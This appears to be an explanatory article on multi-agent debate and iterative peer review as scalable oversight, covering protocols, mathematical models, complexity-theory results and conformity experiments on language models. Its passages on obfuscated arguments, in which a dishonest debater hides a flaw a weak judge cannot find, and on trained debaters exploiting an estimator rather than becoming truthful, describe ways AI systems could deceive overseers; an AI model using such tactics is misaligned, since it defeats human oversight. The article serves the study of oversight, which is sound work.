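# Multi-agent debate and iterative peer review as scalable oversight of AI outputs

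## What it means for AI models to check one another

Multi-agent debate and iterative peer review are methods in which several AI language models exchange text about the same piece of work, in the hope that some will catch mistakes others made. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in a text (the prompt) and produces a continuation. An agent here is one running copy of a model with its own prompt and its own record of the conversation, so three agents may well be three copies of the same model. Researchers use these methods partly to get better answers out of existing models. They also hope to use them to judge answers that nobody checking them could have produced, which is part of a field called scalable oversight.

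### Work that is hard to judge

Developers correct AI systems largely through human judgement. People mark some of a model's outputs as better than others, and developers train the model towards the better ones, so the training is only as good as the marking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how well people can judge them. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn these by copying them. People cannot do other tasks but can recognise when they are done well (the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip). In the hardest tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out such a flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, and somebody must then point out that flaw, and so on.

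*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. An older definition, from 2016, focuses on how to make limited human oversight sufficient for training. Together, these definitions describe scalable oversight as methods that let a weaker or busier overseer judge AI work that is too difficult or too plentiful to check unaided. The overseer may be a person or a weaker model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the demanding condition that the method stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

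Both halves of the definition have everyday examples. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The example for quantity is OpenAI's release on October 6, 2026 of 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within a day. That count includes only the errors that someone had found by then.

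*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), on AI agents that do safety research, argues that training against human reviewers removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. It also argues that models with shared weights and training data may make more closely correlated mistakes than human researchers do. This matters when models check one another, because a checker with the same blind spots as the model it reviews would likely miss the same errors. Such checking is still mostly a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

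### Three arrangements under one name

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. Its own criteria require at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can put opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes one-way feedback and a single agent reflecting on its own answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) instead distinguishes debate that helps a judge assess answers from debate in which the models revise their way to a joint answer. Peer review can serve either purpose. These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by who decides on the answer.

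| | Cooperative debate | Judged debate | Iterative peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Every agent, with an answer and reasons | Two debaters with opposing answers, or one critic of a proposed answer | An author, and reviewers who criticise the draft |
| Who sees what | Each agent sees the question and the others' latest answers | The judge sees the question, the answers and the arguments, but sometimes not the source material | Reviewers see the draft, and the author sees the reviews |
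| Who decides | The group, by vote or consensus | The judge | The reviewers, by accepting or rejecting, or a vote after revision |
| What counts as success | The group's final answer is right | The judge picks the right answer more often than without help | The revision removes errors, or the verdict flags those that remain |

Irving and colleagues designed judged debate as a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the developers train both agents to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only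 two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than weigh everything there is to know about either place. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter, although they also proved a theorem about idealised debaters.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with a weaker model as the judge. They gave two debaters opposite answers to defend on a two-option question, showed the judge their arguments but not their private reasoning, and scored the judge against the known answer. On some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. For comparison, the judge also answered alone and, in a setup called consultancy, questioned a single model arguing for one side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward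 Stronger Models* (2026) describes a simpler form, in which the judge reads a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer.

Assigning two debaters opposite answers guarantees that one of them defends the correct one, but this isn't guaranteed in real use. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) calls it a strong assumption and objects that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether to trust any of the models. If both debaters would give the same wrong answer, the judge has no dispute to settle.

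Peer review between AI models is modelled on academic journal review. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each agent writes a solution, then reviews each of the other solutions step by step, giving a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each review. Each agent then revises its own solution using the reviews it received, and a majority vote decides the answer. This is close to cooperative debate, except that agents send each other criticism of the recipient's work rather than another answer to the question. To test whether that difference matters, Xu and colleagues hid the other agents' solutions at the revision stage, leaving only the reviews. This version beat solution-sharing debate on eight of ten datasets, though by only 0.2 percentage points on two of the eight.

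Other versions give reviewers a veto. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), every reviewer returns a verdict of accept, revise or reject with a list of issues, and a solution passes only if every verdict is "accept" and no listed issues remain.

Accurate criticism does not always lead to a corrected answer, however. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,181 competition mathematics problems to compare a pipeline that had a dedicated reviewer with an open discussion in which three peers had to approve a shared answer unanimously. When the dedicated reviewer raised an alarm, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the peers. Yet useful criticism changed the next answer in only 33.6% of cases in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion, and criticism led to a successful repair 5.1% of the time in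 the pipeline, compared with 28.6% in the discussion. The two designs differ in several ways, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But finding an error, responding to it and fixing it are separate events, and a study that counts only the errors found can make a weak system look strong.

### One round of cooperative debate

The best-known protocol for cooperative debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. One of their tasks was to work out sums such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which comes to 246. With invented answers for three agents, a round goes like this:

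1. Each agent gets the question alone and writes out its working. Agent A gets 12 + 315 − 81 = 246. Agent B takes 3 × 27 to be 71 and arrives at 256. Agent C takes 15 × 21 to be 305 and arrives at 236.
2. A program copies the other two responses into each agent's prompt, with the instruction to "use these opinions carefully as additional advice" and give an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes a new response. B now has before it two workings that put 3 × 27 at 81, and C has two that put 15 × 21 at 315. If both correct their slips, all three agents give 246.
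4. The program either repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new responses or stops and takes the group's answer.

A vote after step 1 would have been a three-way tie. The final answers disagreed, but at each multiplication two of the three workings were right, and that information was available only because the agents shared their working. This is the case for debate in miniature. (It is also a flattering example, because B and C made different mistakes.)

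On the last step practice varies. Du and colleagues relied mainly on the agents converging, which they nearly always did. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most systems use a majority vote, a judge or consensus. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the general form with a closing vote. If $y_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s answer to question $x$ after $t$ rounds, then

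$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\big), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T}),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose answers $i$ can see (its own included), $\mathcal{D}$ is one round of reading and revising, and $\mathcal{V}$ picks the most frequent answer. Setting $T = 0$ removes the debate and leaves a plain vote, which makes voting the natural yardstick for whatever the exchange adds.

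The early results looked very good. With three agents and two rounds of debate, Du and colleagues reported 81.8% accuracy on the arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent, 72.1% for a single agent reflecting on its answer, and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0%, compared with 77.0% for a single agent, 75.0% with reflection, and 81.0% for a majority vote. In some cases every agent started out wrong and the group still finished right, which no vote over the first answers could have achieved.

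These figures are dated, since they come from an early-2023 version of ChatGPT that got a third of such sums wrong by itself. Each of the two tests had one hundred problems. The four-point lead over voting on the word problems is about the size of the paper's error margins (3.5 and 3.9 points), but the lead on the sums is harder to attribute to chance. Debate also used more computation, because three agents who answer and then revise write at least six responses, while a vote among three needs only three. Du and colleagues also reported that some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents confidently affirmed as correct and consistent with everyone else's. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

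### Live exchange and claimed agreement

In a live exchange, two or more running models send each other messages, and each message can respond to the one before. In a claimed agreement, a model's prompt includes a statement that its peers hold some answer, whether or not any peers exist. An experimenter can create a claimed agreement by typing one sentence, which is much less work than running a live exchange.

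Suppose a model has answered 246 to the same sum. In a claimed agreement, the experimenter adds a line to the prompt stating that two other agents got 256, although no other agent has run. The model can keep or change its answer, but there is no other agent to explain the 256 or receive its reply. In a live exchange, a second model has actually calculated 256, and its message includes the step 3 × 27 = 71. The first model replies that 3 × 27 is 81, and the second recalculates and withdraws its answer.

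A real peer's opening message and a typed claim could be identical, and a model reading either one has only the words to go on. But an objection can address the cause of a real peer's mistake, while a typed claim stays the same whatever the reply, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

By this standard, the shortest form of cooperative debate barely counts as live. If the agents answer, read each other's answers and revise once, agent A may well write in its revision that 3 × 27 is not 71, but agent B never reads it. B revises using answers that the other agents wrote before seeing B's work. An objection needs one more round to reach B, and a reply needs another round after that.

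### What can happen to an answer

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 246. When an agent reconsiders its answer, it can correct a wrong answer (256 to 246), abandon the right one (246 to 256), replace one wrong answer with another (256 to 236), or keep the answer it had. If a peer had given the new answer, the first change is beneficial adoption and the second is harmful adoption. An agent that keeps its answer has either resisted any pressure to drop a right answer or missed the error in a wrong one.

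Any of the four outcomes can end in full agreement. If B and C had both taken 3 × 27 to be 71, A would have faced two peers with 256 and might have given in, and the final vote would have been as unanimous as in the successful version above. Agreement from the outset doesn't prove that the answer is right either. In the debates that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses, those that ended after one round had the right answer about 82% of the time. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. Because that sample contains only failures, it gives no estimate of how often debates fail, but it suggests that shared error is a common cause when they do.

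The agreement that agents express can be an artefact of the prompt. Qian had small groups of models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly or hostile instructions. Agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10 to 19% under hostile instructions. Over whole debates, their chosen options stayed the same in more than 90% of comparisons.

Crediting a peer with catching an error requires a wrong first answer, a right second answer, and some evidence that the agent would not have corrected itself. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected all three in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They put multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, kept the questions on which the copies disagreed, and had each copy answer again under separate conditions, which gave 5,200 pairs of agent and question. In the self-reflection control, where agents reconsidered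 without seeing any peer's answer, 37% of the answers changed, including 727 from wrong to right and 452 from right to wrong. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change in the control, 960 switched to a peer's answer in the condition where agents saw which options the others had chosen. Only 349 of those switches corrected an error, while 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

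## What mathematical models predict

When agents read one another's answers, some correct an error and others adopt one. Mathematical models give conditions under which the corrections outnumber the new errors, but they drastically simplify what an agent is and what a message contains. Of two models of cooperative debate published in 2025, one predicts that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged, and the other predicts that it beats a majority vote. The models of judged debate are older and their results are more favorable to debate. Much of the later work has focused on relaxing their assumptions about the debaters.

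### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a list of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose a question has two options and an agent holds the counts (2, 1), with the right option first. The agent draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of turning counts into uncertain probabilities, and then picks an option at random using those probabilities. Each option's overall chance of being picked equals its share of the counts, so this agent is right two times in three.

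A round of debate adds to the counts. Each agent sees the latest answers from its neighbours, among whom the model counts the agent itself, and adds one to an option's count for every neighbour that chose it:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}, \qquad p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s list of counts after round $t$, $c_{i,t}$ is the tally of answers it has just read, and $p_{i,t}$ is its chance of giving the right answer (option 1). Write $\bar{p}_{i,t}$ for the average of that chance over the agent's neighbours. The main theorem is that

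$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t}\mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \bar{p}_{i,t-1} = p_{i,t-1}.$$

If an agent is exactly as likely to be right as its neighbours are on average, a round of debate does not change its expected chance of being right. If this holds in every round, the agent's chance of being right is what mathematicians call a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays the same.

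The arithmetic is easiest with a single message. Let the agent with counts (2, 1) read one answer from another agent with the same counts. With probability 2/3 the answer is right, the counts become (3, 1), and the agent's chance rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 the answer is wrong, the counts become (2, 2), and the chance falls to 1/2. The expected chance afterwards is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

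which is where it started. A vote gets more out of the same agents. If three of them answer independently, at least two are right with probability $(2/3)^3 + 3(2/3)^2(1/3) = 20/27$, or 74%.

That advantage depends on the agents being right more often than not. With the counts reversed to (1, 2), a single agent is right 33% of the time and the majority of three only 26%. Choi and colleagues assume that the right option has the largest count, and they prove that a large enough vote is then almost certain to be right, even if that option's probability is well under half. By the same mathematics, if a common misconception is the most likely answer, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

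The symmetry condition holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, and when identical agents talk only within separate groups. It also holds for an agent that sees nobody and rereads its own answers, so in this model neither self-reflection nor debate among equals has any expected effect. Claimed agreement does have one. If an experimenter types that two peers chose the wrong option, the counts go from (2, 1) to (2, 3) and the agent's chance of answering correctly drops to 2/5. Other runs don't offset this drop, because the claims were not drawn from any agent's belief. The model cannot represent an objection to a particular step or a reply to one, so a real peer and a typed claim differ in the model only in how often their answers are right.

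Breaking the symmetry does not by itself help. In an example from Choi and colleagues, three agents are in a line, and the middle one sees both ends but the ends don't see each other. After a round in which one end agent answers correctly and the other two agents don't, the middle agent's chance of being right is higher than the average of the three, so it is expected to fall slightly in the next round. Agents with different counts have a similar problem. If an agent with counts (5, 1) and another with (1, 5) read both answers, their expected chances move from 5/6 and 1/6 to 3/4 and 1/4, which leaves the average at 1/2.

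### What a round of debate does to the vote

The average can stay the same even when how often the agents are right together changes. For three agents with counts (2, 1) that each read all three answers, the model gives these values before and after the round.

| | Before any exchange | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| A given agent is right | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| The majority is right | 74.1% | 72.4% |
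| All three are right | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| All three are wrong | 3.7% | 5.7% |

After the round, the agents are unanimous more often, but their unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, down from 89%. The final vote is also less useful, because the agents have read the same messages and now tend to be wrong on the same questions.

More rounds widen the spread between runs. For an agent rereading its own answers, the model is equivalent to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Starting with two "right" balls and one "wrong" one, the share of right balls eventually settles, and in a quarter of runs it settles below one half. The average share over all runs stays at 2/3. A flat average is therefore consistent with Du and colleagues' observation that some debates end in confident agreement on a wrong answer.

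A standard formula measures what the shared errors cost. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two agents' correctness, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The number of effective independent voters among $n$ agents is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of $n_{\text{eff}}$. If each agent is right with probability $p$, the share of right votes among $n$ independent agents has variance $p(1-p)/n$. If any two agents' votes have correlation $r$, the variance is multiplied by $1+(n-1)r$. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent agents that would give this same variance.

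With three agents and $r = 0.5$, the formula gives $3/2 = 1.5$ effective votes. After the round of debate in the table, $r$ falls to 1/12, and three agents give $3/(7/6) \approx 2.57$ effective votes. Each added agent helps less, since the number of effective votes can never exceed $1/r$ (*Odds Law*, 2026). At $r = 0.5$, even a thousand agents give no more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to AI judges and finds that nine of them give two effective votes.

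The formula is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that for three voters this depends on how often all three are right at once, which pairwise correlations do not determine. In that paper's model, all agents have the same chance of being right on a given question, but that chance varies between questions. With $p = 2/3$ and a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the majority is right 68% of the time. With the same $p$ and $r$, the majority is right 70% of the time if all three agents copy one answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half.

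### Conditions under which debate helps

Debate improves on the neutral result if right messages have more influence than wrong ones. In the one-message example, let a right answer count double. The counts then become (4, 1) with probability 2/3 and (2, 2) with probability 1/3, and the expected chance of being right is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.70.$$

This is a gain of about three percentage points from one message. The result is still below the 74% from a three-way vote, but this update can build up gains over rounds, unlike the neutral one. There is no direct way to identify the correct messages during the debate, so the extra weight has to be based on something that is only correlated with correctness.

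In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. In the mathematical version, the counts grow by the neighbours' confidence instead of by one. They prove that if confidence is positively correlated with correctness, the expected chance of being right rises from round to round. But their proof averages the size of an update separately from its direction, so the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than positive correlation. Suppose wrong answers always come with confidence 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while right answers come with confidence 1 in 51% of cases and almost 0 in the rest. Right answers have the higher average confidence, yet the (2, 1) agent's expected chance of being right falls from 0.667 to 0.663.

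In practice, a larger obstacle is probably that language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues had to train their models first to state confidence that matched their accuracy, and then to use the confidence that other models stated. If the agents are most confident about their shared mistakes, weighting by confidence moves the group towards those mistakes.

Their other proposal is to start from more varied answers. They sample ten candidates and choose five with as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% with a small Qwen model, and from 74% to 90% with a small Llama model. The later updating is still neutral, but according to their theorem the starting position improves, assuming that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed as those with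 fewer.

That assumption fails in the counting model whenever the agents are mostly right to begin with. If the (2, 1) agent receives two messages chosen for variety, one right and one wrong, its counts become (3, 2) and its chance of being right falls from 67% to 60%. The same messages raise a (1, 2) agent's chance from 33% to 40%. Variety therefore helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones, unless the agents can do more with a message than count it. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found ordinary debate more useful on datasets where single models scored badly.

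Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, assume that agents can do more. In their model every question has a hidden "concept", roughly the correct way to understand it, and agents are uncertain which concept applies. A peer's message $z_j$ is evidence about the concept $\theta$, and an agent combines it with the question $x$ by Bayes' rule:

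$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\ldots,z_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

The product at the end lets one good argument outweigh several bad ones. Suppose an agent is undecided between a right and a wrong reading of a problem. One peer gives a careful derivation that would be nine times as likely if the right reading were true. Two others give the wrong answer with vague reasons, each twice as likely under the wrong reading. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of the right reading, or 69%. A vote among the three peers would pick the wrong answer. An agent that started at (1, 1) and only counted its peers' answers would end at (2, 3), with a 40% chance of being right.

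Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats a majority vote over the initial answers under five main assumptions. The first two are that the true concept makes both the question and the right answers more likely than any other concept does. The next two are that no agent rules out any concept from the start, and that the agents' responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed. The last is that at least one initial response is a "seed", meaning it fits the true concept better than any false one.

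The prediction depends mostly on the last two assumptions. If the careful derivation in the example were only three times as likely under the right reading, the seed condition would still hold, but the odds would be 3 to 4 and the agent would lean towards the wrong answer. Under the model's updating rule, the seed therefore has to favour the truth strongly enough to outweigh the other responses.

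The independence assumption is doubtful after the first round, since agents in a debate read and repeat each other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate it. Suppose an agent starts with even odds and three peers independently give an answer, with each message twice as likely under the wrong reading. The odds for that reading are then 8 to 1. If two of the peers copied the third, the odds should be 2 to 1, but an agent that treats all three as independent still arrives at 8 to 1. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) concludes from a model of this type that varied responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis, while correlated ones can entrench a shared misconception.

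Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems do not contradict each other because they describe different conditions. The paper proposes that one agent answer alone and consult peers only when the probabilities it gave to its own words suggest that it is unsure. It proves that accuracy then rises by at least the product of three numbers: how often the agent is unsure, how often the peers it consults supply a strong correct response, and how much such a response helps. If these were 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, accuracy would rise by at least 3 points. But the proof assumes that consulting peers does no harm, on average, when none of them supplies a correct response. That assumption needs separate evidence, because much of the case against debate is that wrong peers do harm.

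The disagreement is therefore about whether language model agents give a sound argument more weight than a popular one, which no theorem can settle.

### A weak judge and two perfect debaters

The theory of judged debate concerns how hard a question a weak judge can settle by listening to two strong debaters, who need not come to agree. Irving and colleagues approached this using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They modeled the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If an agent can give it a solution to check, it can decide those in NP. With two debaters and a polynomial number of steps, it can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with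 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE, which complexity theorists believe is much larger than NP, includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce a large claim to one the judge can check. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 26. The rules make her split the claim, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The other debater, Bob, knows that the upper range has only 10 and challenges that half. Alice must split each challenged claim again, and because her parts add up to a false total, at least one of them is always false. After about seven challenges, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13 without counting any primes. For a range up to a million, about 20 challenges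 would be enough. If Alice starts with the true count, she can split it into true parts every time, so Bob has no false claim to expose.

The theorem assumes optimal play. Bob must always know which half is false, which in general requires both debaters to be able to solve any problem in PSPACE. No real system can do this. The theorem also requires the debaters to respond to each other. Bob's challenge depends on how Alice has just split her claim, and Alice's next split depends on what Bob challenged. If Alice could make only one statement and nobody could answer it, she would just be giving the judge a solution to check, and the judge could decide only problems in NP.

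### Flaws that neither debater can find

The argument has a gap because real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can produce an argument with a flaw that the opponent has no feasible way to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits the researcher Beth Barnes with identifying this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020.

For example, Alice may claim that a number thousands of digits long is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. In fact the number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one range up to its square root contains a factor and exactly one of her thousand subclaims is false. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe.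 If he challenges a range at random, he has one chance in a thousand of choosing the false one. Alice need not know where the flaw is either. (A real judge could simply run the primality test, of course, but most questions have no such test.)

The judge cannot distinguish this debate from one about a genuine prime, in which all thousand subclaims are true and Bob has no flaw to find. If the judge believes arguments that survive a challenge, Alice can win with false claims, but if the judge distrusts them, she can lose with true ones. Giving both debaters equal ability does not solve the problem, because finding the false subclaim can be much harder than writing the argument.

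Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier fix, works for debaters with limited computing power, but Li and colleagues report that it applies only to a narrower class of problems. When a problem is broken down into a tree of subclaims, this method can reduce the number of human judgements to one, but the debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole tree.

### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, now the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to point to a flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues there until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Alice gains by exposing bad estimates and Bob by making good ones.

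In the prime number example, Bob could give each range a probability of 0.999. Alice cannot tell the false range from the 999 true ones, so she cannot pick out the estimate that is badly off. Yet if the ranges are treated as independent, Bob's estimates imply a probability of only $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ that all of them hold, which casts doubt on the whole argument even though Bob has not located its flaw.

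The same move would also defeat a true claim. If the number really is prime, Bob may be unable to tell, and his estimates again leave the conclusion at 37%. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the conclusion. The prime argument is far from stable. The guarantee against a dishonest prover does not require stability, so an unstable argument leads to true claims being rejected, but not to false ones being accepted. For oversight, rejecting true claims is better than accepting false ones, but a method that rejects most true claims would be of little use.

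The protocol requires Bob to be capable and responsive. Li and colleagues explain that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that wins, but it may depend on hers in complicated ways. The guarantee also holds only on average over a range of questions, so a particular false claim could still get through.

Training may not produce such a Bob. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models judging the final subclaims. The agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and they did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn from incentives that favour honesty in theory. But their models were tiny, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to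 state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models would learn.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

The protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 includes a stability test. Everyone agrees in advance on how the truth of a claim follows from its subclaims. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and marks each as true or false. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these marks. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the remaining claim.

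Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding an error, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the claim, she might be wrong about only one of them, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The rules prevent her from relying on such a narrow margin.

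The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$, so that any set of changes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \geq 1 \;\text{ for every set } B \text{ whose reversal changes the conclusion.}$$

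In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong marks would overturn it, so those marks have a combined weight of at least 1. If the sum of all the weights is at most $\rho$, Bob picks a wrongly marked subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

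With a limit of 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. The judge has to repeat the debate about 190 times to catch it with 95% probability, but checking all three levels in full, with 99 subclaims per claim, would take almost a million judgements. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. This holds for each individual question, and neither side can do better by departing from the honest strategy.

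The protocol limits Alice to arguments that can tolerate some error in their subclaims. If a conclusion needs all $n$ of its subclaims to be true, the sensitivity is $n$, so the protocol doesn't help with an ordinary proof of a thousand necessary steps. The judge must also be reliable. If the judge made random mistakes on 1% of final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time, so the protocol could no longer treat a single loss as decisive.

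Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only through verdicts. Any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ verdicts, even when Bob is honest and the whole argument is visible. To improve on this, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how the judge reaches a verdict or exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

| | The judge | The debaters | Who must be able to respond |
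|---|---|---|---|
| Debate under optimal play | Checks one simple claim correctly | Can solve any problem in PSPACE | Both: Bob must find the flaw, and Alice must defend what he challenges |
| Prover-estimator debate | Checks simple claims correctly | Have limited computing power; Bob's estimates are a good response to Alice's strategy | Both: Bob must estimate each new set of subclaims, and Alice must choose one and divide it |
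| The October 2026 protocol | Checks simple claims correctly, and agrees to the rule for combining them | Have limited computing power; an honest Alice can find a stable argument and answer its subclaims | Alice must defend the subclaim chosen; Bob needs only a calculation and a source of random numbers |

Bob's part in the October 2026 protocol is so mechanical that the judge could do it with a short program. The judge could not use a recording of Bob's choices instead, because if Alice could see in advance which subclaims he would pick, she could put her false marks elsewhere.

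## Experiments in which one model is told that its peers agree

In the counting model, an agent becomes less likely to answer correctly when an experimenter's prompt attributes the wrong option to two peers. Researchers have run this experiment on real models many times, partly because it requires only one model and one prompt, and the peers need not exist. The results show how readily a model gives up a right answer. Some of these studies also present their results as findings about groups of agents, which the design alone does not support.

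### Asch's experiment with a model as the subject

The psychologist Solomon Asch published the original version of this design in 1951. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes it and adapts it to language models. Asch put a volunteer in a room with seven to nine actors and asked everyone which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The actors answered first, and on certain trials they all named the same, obviously wrong line. Volunteers went along with them on about 32% of those trials. When a single actor gave the right answer instead, the figure fell to about 5.5%. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), three actors were enough to produce the full effect.

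Soffer and colleagues put twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in the volunteer's place. A trial goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question alone. If it gets the question wrong, the experimenters drop it.
2. In a new conversation, the model gets the same question with seven added lines such as "Participant 1: C", all naming the same wrong option.
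3. The model answers again, normally with just a letter.

The peers are scripted. No second model runs, the seven lines contain no reasons, and the prompt leaves out the model's own earlier answer. The score is

$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{trials on which the model gives the peers' wrong answer}}{\text{all scored trials}}.$$

If the model switches to a wrong option other than the one its peers endorsed, the trial counts only in the denominator. Every scored trial starts from a right answer, so the rate can measure only harmful adoption.

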